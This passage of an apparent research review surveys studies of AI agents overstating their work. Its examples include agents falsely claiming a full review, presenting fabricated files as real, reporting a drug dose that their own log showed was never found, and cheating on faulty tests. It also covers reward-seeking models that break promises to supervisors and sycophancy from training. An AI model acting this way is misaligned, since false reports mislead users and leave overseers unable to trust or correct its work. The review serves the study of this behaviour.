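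A file counted as opened if any tool, including a search or a bulk command, gave the agent even one line found nowhere else in the collection. Even by this very lenient test, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both outcomes misleading, a total of 80.4%. The agent admitted the gap in the remaining 19.6%.

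The first four columns of figures below are shares of all runs. The last is the share of incomplete runs that were misleading.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading when incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
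| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |

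Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually did not mention what it had skipped, while Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed a full review. A user who trusts explicit statements and treats silence as a warning would have been misled less often by Grok-4.6.

Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have reviewed all the files in another 409. Even if they claimed a full review in all of those 366 runs, more than half of such claims were false.

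These figures somewhat understate the problem, because an agent that saw one line of each file and claimed to have read everything would count as having done the job. Agents saw every distinctive line of the collection in only 19.3% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs where they opened every file, they saw less than half of the lines.

Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, after finding that simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

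### What a false claim of full review can hide

Smyth and colleagues planted the defects to find out whether the agents had skipped files that mattered, since a false claim to have read everything would otherwise do little harm. Before running the agents, they recorded every line needed to recognise each defect and confirmed that a model given only the relevant files would report the defect.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, those that kept silent about a gap missed 42.0%, and those that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, because the researchers pooled all five and some defects were harder to find, but skipped files clearly explain much of it. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

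The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, at 76.8%. A false claim of a full review therefore does its harm by removing the user's reason to look further, not by making the agent miss more. Someone deciding whether to release a payments service can ask for the rest if the agent says "I checked 60 of the 221 files". If it says "I reviewed the full codebase", they have no reason to ask, and the service may go live with a fault that lets customers into each other's accounts.

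An agent can also open a file and still misreport what is in it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one of the defective proofs by itself and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs the model restated the faulty step correctly, without mentioning the change, and approved the proof. In those runs it also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of the text it was given. OverclaimBench would record the file as opened, so its figures for overclaiming leave out cases like this.

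### Tasks that cannot be done

An agent can always finish a file review with enough effort, but when a task is impossible, it can only report the failure or hide it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 200 tasks with something essential broken or missing in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* The title refers to research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors.

| What was wrong | What the researchers counted | Average | Range across models |
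|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | No mention of the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file lacked the information | No mention of the gap | 76.4% | 55.0% to 90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was nearby | Use of the other file without disclosure | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90.0% |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | No mention of the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% to 97.5% |
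| The file did not exist online | No mention of the failed download | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

In some of the download tasks, the agent wrote a document itself, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the real one. This happened in 22.3% of cases when the download tool was missing and in 45.0% when the file did not exist. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if either its answer or the invented file contained any hint that the content was made up. GPT-5 often wrote such files but labelled them as synthetic, so its fabrication rates were 5% and 0%, respectively.

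Many of these reports contradicted the agent's own record. In one case, an agent looked for the dose of a blood thinner. Its log read "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

Guo and colleagues define deception with a function Φ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. By their definition, an agent deceives its user when Φ(report) > Φ(run), meaning that the report looks like a success but the run was a failure. Taken literally, this would also cover honest mistakes, such as misreading a table and giving the wrong total. The experiment mostly avoids this problem because the tools returned error messages or the needed information was plainly absent.

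The format and wording of the request affected how often agents reported failures. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report a problem. Removing that requirement cut the rate of unreported failure from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced the rates for three models from 64–83% to 25–50%. Users are therefore more likely to hear about failures if they ask agents to report them and leave room for this in the answer, but agents may still not report them.

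The models all date from 2025 or earlier. The agents could not properly complete any of the tasks, so the rates describe what agents did after something had gone wrong, which happens in only some of their work.

### Reports from real programming sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 work reports with the session logs and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the logs contradicted it or if it went beyond what the logs established. The reports were a random sample from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents on their own projects.

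To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims belong to more than one of the four categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | A form was reported complete, but two of its controls were unchanged |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A report gave 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
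| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A report named a definite cause of silent audio without isolating it |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | A health check on an old version served as proof that a new one was running |

Yang and colleagues divide overstated success into three patterns. In the most common, found in 110 claims, the agent called work complete when a required part was missing. In another 71 claims, it promised behaviour that the code did not provide under some condition the code was supposed to handle. In 56, it treated an intermediate result, such as a passing test, as proof that the whole feature worked.

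One agent reported "Done" after working on a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it joins a project. It had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result to the project's main repository, but the pull request was linked to a contributor's own copy. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which didn't help, then found the contributor's copy, pushed the work there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

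The agent had done nearly all the work it reported as "Done". It could have found the problem by checking the pull request before reporting, as it did at the end. It would be the same error to report a checkout repair as finished when it had passed every test but never reached the live shop.

Sorting out a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, though one case in ten took more than half an hour. The shares in the table may not match those among all unfaithful claims, because users are more likely to notice a missing feature than a wrong explanation. The 37.24% figure comes from the random sample, so it avoids this problem, but it could be too low because the researchers did not count claims they couldn't settle from the available records.

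Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used the same collection to measure how much of an agent's work its final report covers. Across 5,115 sessions, the report referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. Leaving out most actions is not misconduct, since a typical session had 59 of them and users don't need a list of every file the agent opened. But the typical report made only four claims, and users can rarely reconstruct from a report what the agent did. When a model tried to do so from the report alone, its reconstructions scored about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

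Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. They turned the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of actions such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report appears, in order, in each of the others:

Repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that two lists share in the same order, and |R| is the length of the report. Suppose an agent plans to read the payment code, edit it and run the tests, but stops after the edit and reports all three steps. The report matches the plan on three steps out of three and the log on two out of three, so repair is 1/3. A positive repair means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

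Median repair was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. Repair rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, but part of this relationship is built into the measure. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any steps that the report shares with the plan also appear in the log, so repair can't be above zero.

Individual cases are better evidence that agents report planned steps as completed. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, an agent claimed to have created a pull request but had only inspected earlier results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used a model to count such claims and got 35.3%, but the model agreed poorly with human labels, so they draw no conclusion from that number.

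### Why the figures range from 2% to 80%

The research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 coding sessions from SWE-chat and its own work, and found severe misrepresentation of success in 1.8%. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37.24% comes largely from the same source, so most of the difference can't be due to the choice of data.

The threshold for severity explains much more. Transluce counted a case as severe only if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or was flagrant. In one flagrant case, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent made up a decision for each and recorded them all as the user's. Transluce did not count a case as severe when an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" without being able to see the page. It also treated cases with unclear evidence of severity as not severe, and used a second model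 to argue against every finding of severity. Yang and colleagues had no such threshold, so they counted a report as unfaithful even if it only got the number of to-do items wrong.

| What was counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reports in OverclaimBench | Runs with unread files | 80.4% |
| The same reports | All runs | 54.6% |
| Unreported failures to read a file (Guo and colleagues) | Tasks with a broken reading tool | 62.5% |
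| Reports with at least one unfaithful claim (Yang and colleagues) | Sampled reports from real sessions | 37.2% |
| Unfaithful claims (Yang and colleagues) | Individual claims in those reports | About 20% |
| Severe misrepresentation of success (Transluce) | Coding sessions | 1.8% |

The rates also depend on what they are a share of. OverclaimBench's 80.4% falls to 54.6% when the total includes the runs in which agents opened every file. The figure of about 20% for individual claims follows from the accuracy statistics Yang and colleagues publish for their detector. It is lower than the share of unfaithful reports because a report contains about six claims that can be checked against the record, and one unfaithful claim makes the whole report unfaithful.

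Changing the denominator can reverse a conclusion. Smyth and colleagues ran an extra experiment in which they either required or prohibited six models from using subagents, helper agents that take on parts of a job. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading was 80.7% without subagents and 93.8% with them, and the researchers conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. But subagents also cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, so the share of all reviews that misled the user fell from 46.0% to 30.5%. A user choosing between the settings should therefore prefer subagents, although a user who already knows that a review is incomplete has even less reason to expect an agent using them to disclose it.

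The third influence is the choice of task. OverclaimBench uses long, tedious reviews and Guo and colleagues used impossible requests, while SWE-chat includes whatever programmers needed. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes frequent overselling by AI agents. He notes that he often gives them very difficult or hard-to-check work, which probably makes the problem more common and more visible. SWE-chat is also biased, because it covers programmers who chose to publish their logs and may be missing sessions they abandoned.

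The rates from real sessions are a better guide than OverclaimBench for a user with a small, easily tested request. OverclaimBench is more relevant to someone who asks an agent to read 500 documents overnight, because its tasks are similar to that job and checking the result by hand would mean reading the documents.

### What developers report

AI companies describe each major model's abilities and safety test results in a published document called a system card. Some cards now include measures of false reporting. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 may pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

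According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of runs. The figures don't conflict because the tests are different, but a low score on a developer's test doesn't guarantee honest reports on a longer job.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

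Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows system-prompt instructions to assert things it knows to be false. A business could exploit this by instructing its assistant to tell customers that their repairs are finished when they are not.

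## Why do models assure users of more than they deliver?

Models assure users of more than they deliver partly out of ignorance. A model with no information about its runtime cannot tell that it will not be running on Friday morning, and one that judges its own work badly can mistakenly report a broken fix as finished. But Tang and colleagues found that open models without tools still failed in a quarter of replies after being given the facts of the runtime, and agents also report work that their own logs contradict. Training may account for the rest, by rewarding answers that please people or reports that look successful, or by teaching models phrases from people who were able to keep their word.

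### How ratings can reward a pleasing answer

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, this model learns from example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same request, and developers adjust the assistant to produce more answers like the preferred ones. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses these comparisons to train a preference model that scores answers. The assistant then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

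Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the assistant. Suppose 56% of raters prefer "I'll send the report by 9" to "I can't work after this message, but here's a draft." A typical preference model sets the scores s₁ and s₂ so that 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)) equals the share who prefer the first answer. Here the promise scores about 0.24 higher. Because it has this advantage every time, enough training would make the assistant promise almost always if nothing else affected the score, even though 44% of raters preferred the honest answer. Raters also usually judge an answer before they could know whether any report will arrive.

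In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. They had GPT-4 label the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness, and tested which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. When they selected answers that scored highly with the preference model behind Claude 2, and trained a model to produce such answers, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

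### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day.

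The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy specifically. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

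OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once, so its account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. The account doesn't mention invented deadlines or false reports of finished work, but the same mechanism could encourage them. A user who gives a thumbs-up to "I'll send the report by 9" is rating the promise before knowing whether the report will arrive.

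### Newer evidence on where sycophancy comes from

Studies from late 2026 suggest that human ratings matter less than this history implies. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. The table shows their results averaged across the models; higher figures mean more sycophancy.

| Behaviour | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
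|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The largest increase in sycophancy came from training on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Human ratings may still be partly responsible, because the example answers may come from older assistants, and a new assistant could inherit sycophancy that ratings had produced in an earlier one. OpenAI, for instance, describes fine-tuning on responses "written by humans or existing models".

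In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that all the base models they tested gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user simply objected ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), base models mostly kept their answer, while every model with later training dropped it more often than its base model did. This seems to conflict with the first row of the table. One possible reason is that the objections in *Don't Blame The Preferences* included arguments and citations, so base models may yield to claims but not to mere disapproval. An impatient user who writes "That's too slow" is mostly expressing disapproval, so the effect of later training is more relevant here than the weight base models give to claims.

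The raters' own preference for validation also looks weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons. Raters chose the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. In one dataset, however, raters favoured validating answers to mistaken moral claims by 23.4 points.

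Many developers now use AI graders alongside human raters, and these graders can also make models more likely to agree inappropriately with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with graders whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than a model whose graders played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and when values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Giving a model a profile of the user just before the question, with no further training, had a larger effect, averaging 6.97 points across 14 models.

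Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found little sign that companies would gain from making assistants more flattering. In their experiment with 1,500 people, participants found an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot still gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Across 102 other models, sycophancy did not trend upward over time.

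These studies measure agreement, flattery and one-sided advice, not promises or completion reports. A model that gives in to a user about a medical fact might also agree to a deadline it can't meet, but none of these studies tests this.

### Anxious and impatient users

The most direct test of sycophancy would be to have a calm user and an anxious user request the same report, then count the false assurances each receives. Several studies come close. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists urgency and pleading among the pressures that can lead agents to appease a user. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents respond to false blame for a mistake, sometimes with added urgency or emotion. It records whether they damage correct work, but not what they promise.

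*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) compares agents' reports with their logs on 477 tasks that add some form of pressure. The pressures include orders from an authority, threats to the agent's future use, broken tools and limits on checking, but not a worried user. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Claude Opus 5 made no misleading reports in the runs that the automated judge could settle.

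An anxious user is clearly not necessary for false reports, since the agents in OverclaimBench often made them without any such pressure.

### Graders that cannot see the work

Much of an agent's training uses an automated grader instead of a human rater. The grader scores the agent's attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final message, it may be unable to tell finished work from a claim that the work is finished.

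Halstead and Westover describe a model that has used a different method from the one the user requested and is running out of time. It can start over, admit what it did, or claim to have followed the instructions. A grader that cannot see the model's reasoning will, all else being equal, rate the false claim highest. They add that honesty can score better when the answer is wrong, because a grader may be more lenient if the model admitted it didn't check everything.

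Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader gives 1 point for a report of finished work, 0.4 for an honest report of partial work, and 0 for a false claim that it detects. If it detects a fraction q of false claims, a false claim scores 1 − q on average, which is more than the honest report's 0.4 whenever q is below 0.6. A grader that places test orders on the checkout page might detect 90% of false claims, so they would average 0.1. A grader that only reads the report might detect 10%, so they would average 0.9. Training strengthens whatever scored well, so a model can learn to make false claims without intending to deceive anyone.

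A score can reward a fake deliverable even when it is based on more than the agent's final message. In another *AgentDecept* task, the user asked the agent to forward a return label to a friend, but the label's file was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for task completion.

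### Apparent-success-seeking

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for a model's tendency to make its work look successful, sometimes at the expense of doing it well. He thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. His examples come mostly from working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that its operations could be interrupted. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had carried out the conversion, it said it hadn't.

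Greenblatt also tried requiring agents to state that they had completed the task and a checklist before they could stop. They sometimes stated this when it was false. But when he asked an agent directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said right away that it had not. The information was available to the model in these cases, so ignorance is a poor explanation for leaving it out of the report.

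The parts that agents skipped tended to be difficult and hard to check, as the grading explanation predicts. But Greenblatt is inferring the cause from how finished models behave, without having seen their training. He says it is often unclear whether an example shows a bad incentive or a lack of ability, and he suspects that these are learned habits, not deliberate deception. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be a leading obstacle. He expected similar problems to persist on tasks that even experts struggle to judge.

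Agents may also lose track of what is unfinished. *Polished but Unresolved* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that often submitted neat travel plans without meeting all the user's requirements. At points where it was likely to submit too early, the model continued working only 28% of the time, compared with 87% when the researchers added a list of unmet requirements and possible next steps. This is consistent with the model losing track of those requirements, but the list could also have interrupted a trained habit of finishing early.

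### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of grader incentives more directly. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that focused on ability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

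Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

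The 9% and 87% in the second row come from two copies of the same model, so they don't show a rise in lying. Before seeing any documents, the late version already broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, and the documents about a grader that rewards honesty brought that rate down. The late version therefore behaved by default much as it did when it believed that completion was what counted.

In one example of its reasoning, the late version of the model called its plan "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and carried it out anyway. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the study's summary on OpenAI's website, warns that such a model might stop being honest if it realised nobody was monitoring it.

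This is stronger evidence than Greenblatt's examples because the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader and compared the results. It also suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to those beliefs. But they tested versions that were never released, and the experiment measures whether a model breaks a promise it had to make, not whether it makes too many.

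Released models differed widely in a related test. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the tests was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. When models cheated, they clearly explained the conflict to the user only 27% of the time. All five models probably learned partly from automated graders and, if so, such training doesn't inevitably lead to cheating.

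### Phrases copied from people

People often write "I'll get back to you tomorrow" at work, and most of them will be there the next day to follow up. A model that learns from such messages could learn to write the sentence without gaining any ability to follow up. Copying could also explain why chatbots gave users human excuses, such as trouble exporting a large file.

No study seems to have traced a chatbot's promises to particular phrases in its training data, so the evidence is indirect. The best evidence comes from tests by Tang and colleagues, in which models promised action by somebody else far more often when they were support agents than when they were general assistants. This looks like imitation, since human support staff often say that a colleague will call. But a model might also make the same promise by reasoning that a company's support desk has colleagues who could call.

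*Don't Blame The Preferences* adds a little support to the idea that models learn to overpromise from example answers, because it shows that a model can pick up a social habit from such answers alone. The researchers also measured how strongly each set of training data triggered a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy, and the highest-scoring sets all consisted of example answers. They caution that this doesn't prove the examples caused the behaviour, and they did not look for promises.

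### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different patterns, which researchers could test without knowing how a company trained its model.

| Explanation | False assurances should be more common when | They should become rarer when |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | The user sounds anxious or clearly hopes for a yes | The user says that bad news is welcome |
| Apparent success | The work is hard to check | The model believes the grader rewards honesty |
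| Copied phrases | The model plays a role in which people often make such promises | Developers remove those promises from the example answers |
| Losing track | The job is long | The model sees a list of what is unfinished |

Different assurances may have different explanations. Poor grading is the best-supported explanation for false completion reports, which agents make even when nobody is pressing them. It is a less convincing explanation for a chatbot's promise to email a file tomorrow. Copying or eagerness to please could explain that promise more simply, but the evidence for both is weaker.

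An experiment to separate these causes could start with an open model that has been trained on example answers but has had no preference training or reinforcement learning. Researchers would ask it for reports that it has no way to deliver later. Half the requests would come from a calm user and half from an anxious one, all with the same deadline, and the model would act as a support agent in half of each group. If it already made many promises it couldn't keep, ratings and graders in its own training could not be the cause. If it made more of these promises to anxious users, a tendency to please users would be part of the explanation.

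They would then train two copies on the same long file reviews. One copy's grader would see only the final report, and the other's would also see the log. Afterwards, both copies would do new reviews and answer the original requests again. If the first copy reported more unfinished reviews as complete than the second, the grader's limited view would be the cause, since nothing else differed. If both copies still promised Friday's report as often as before, that habit would have to have another cause.

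## When may an assistant say "this will be done", and what should it say otherwise?

A developer who wants to stop a model from giving assurances too readily has to decide which ones it should still give. A rule against false assurances isn't enough, because an assistant that thinks a fix has a 70% chance of working can't tell whether "the fix will work" is false. The shop's owner still has to decide tonight whether to keep taking orders.

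There are serious arguments for three policies. The assistant could predict and report but never promise, it could promise only what it has already arranged or otherwise controls, or it could commit firmly whenever success is likely enough.

### Only predict and report

Philosophers disagree about whether an assistant can owe anyone anything, so an assistant that says "I'll send the report by 9" may be offering the user a claim that nobody will honour. A prediction avoids this and can be more informative. "There's about a 90% chance that the report will be ready by 9" helps the user plan, and anyone can later compare a series of such predictions with what happened. Owens's duties to have reasonable grounds and to warn would still apply, so the user would keep some protection.

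This policy might change the assistant's wording without changing what users expect, since someone who has just asked for a report will probably take either wording as a promise.

It is also odd for an assistant to predict whether it will do something it could simply do. Suppose a user asks for a review of 221 files before a release, and the assistant answers that there is a 30% chance it will read them all. The forecast might be accurate, since agents in OverclaimBench opened every file in only about a third of runs. But the user has asked the assistant to read the files and nothing prevents it from doing so, so it should read them all instead of offering a forecast.

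### Promise only what the assistant has arranged

A rule that allowed only what Tang and colleagues call anchored promises would be easy to apply, because the assistant would just need to check whether it had created the scheduled task, without estimating anything.

Such a rule would also permit more promises as products improve. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, a scheduled task in ChatGPT Work can start when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or a pull request changes on GitHub. For a Plus or Pro subscriber, the assistant could therefore use such a task to back the promise "If the payment company emails back, I'll add its answer to the report." Free users' tasks can't respond to events or run at an exact time, so the assistant could promise those users a report tomorrow morning, but not one by 9:00.

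The rule's weakness is that an arrangement only makes the work start. If a task were scheduled for 8:55, the rule would let the assistant promise a report by 9:00, even if every earlier report had taken at least 22 minutes. The assistant could in principle keep that promise, but would almost certainly break it.

The rule is also stricter than the standards people apply to each other. A watchmaker can guarantee a watch for a year without controlling every spring in it, because the guarantee is a promise to repair or replace the watch if it stops. A company could similarly back "The fix will work" by promising to compensate the shop for any further double charges, but the assistant could make that promise only if the company had authorised it.

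### Commit when success is likely enough

People constantly commit to things they can't be sure of. A plumber who says "I'll be there at ten" might get stuck behind an accident, and everyone knows this. Listing the possible accidents would be tiresome and wouldn't make him more honest. On this view, "will" tells the hearer that something is likely enough to plan around.

Constant hedging is a failure too. If an assistant adds "but I can't guarantee it" to everything, it gives the same warning about a job that almost never fails and one that fails half the time, so users learn to ignore it. Caution can also lead an assistant to refuse tasks it could do. The capability card tested by Tang and colleagues led models to refuse more of the reminders they could have set.

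It is hard to decide how likely an outcome must be before an assistant may promise it. The threshold depends on what the user stands to lose, and using any threshold assumes that a speaker should consult the odds before promising, which some philosophers deny.

### Promising against the evidence

A smoker may promise their partner that they will quit while knowing that most attempts fail. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), the philosopher Berislav Marušić examines the apparent dilemma in such promises. It seems irrational for the smoker to believe they will quit, because the evidence suggests they won't, but promising without that belief seems insincere.

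Marušić argues that the belief can be rational because quitting is up to the smoker. When people ask themselves whether they will do something that depends on their own effort, they are deciding what to do, and the relevant considerations are reasons for doing it, such as their health or their partner's wishes. A smoker who looks up the failure rate and concludes "I'll probably start again" is treating their own conduct as something outside their control. The failure rate doesn't settle whether this smoker will quit, but it still matters because it indicates how hard quitting will be and what precautions to take.

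Evidentialists reply that beliefs about oneself, like any others, should follow the evidence. They can count a smoker's determination as evidence if determined smokers quit more often than others, but it should raise the smoker's confidence only as much as it raises their chances. If the chances are still poor, the smoker should promise to try, or promise to quit and admit the odds. A defender of Marušić can answer that a promise to try is much weaker, and that few people would be content with "I promise to try to be faithful" at their wedding.

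Marušić's argument shows why an assistant shouldn't forecast a 30% chance of reading 221 files. Reading them is up to the assistant, in the sense that it has the files and the tools, so it should decide whether to read them instead of estimating the odds.

The argument doesn't fit the rest of the checkout case well. Once the assistant's turn ends, its effort can no longer change whether the fix works. The report does depend on later work, but a separate run will do that work on Friday, perhaps with a newer model. Thursday's run can affect that work only through what it leaves behind, such as a scheduled task and clear notes. Many likely causes of failure, such as a crashed job or a missing permission, also have nothing to do with effort.

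Even if the argument applied, it would justify only the speaker's belief, because the hearer isn't deciding whether to make the effort. The smoker's partner may trust the smoker out of love, and that trust may help the smoker quit. A shop owner has no comparable reason to trust an assistant despite its record, and needs to know how often its fixes last.

### When should the user rely on an assurance?

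Suppose that relying on an assurance brings the user a gain G if it holds and a loss L if it fails, compared with not relying on it. In the checkout case, relying means keeping the page open overnight. G is the profit from a night of normal sales, and L is the net cost of refunds, complaints and lost customers if the double charges continue. If the assurance has a chance p of holding, the average result of relying is

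pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p exceeds L/(G + L). The table applies the formula to a fix with a 70% chance of working, for shops that would each gain 100 if it worked.

| Loss if the fix fails | Chance needed to justify relying | Average result of relying at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | Gain of 62.5 |
| 100 | 50% | Gain of 40 |
| 400 | 80% | Loss of 50 |
| 1,900 | 95% | Loss of 500 |

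If the assistant says "The fix will work", all four owners get the same encouragement, although two of them should close the page. None of them learns that the fix has a 30% chance of failing, and the owners with the most to lose are hurt most by not knowing.

It also discourages checking. Suppose a test would show for certain whether the fix works, and the owner would keep the page open only if the fix passed. The average result is then pG minus the cost of the test. At 70%, an owner with 400 to lose would make 70 on average before paying for the test, so any test that costs less than 70 is worth running. At 99%, the owner would already make 95 on average without the test, so the test would be worth only 4. An owner who takes "will" to mean near certainty would reasonably skip the test in both cases.

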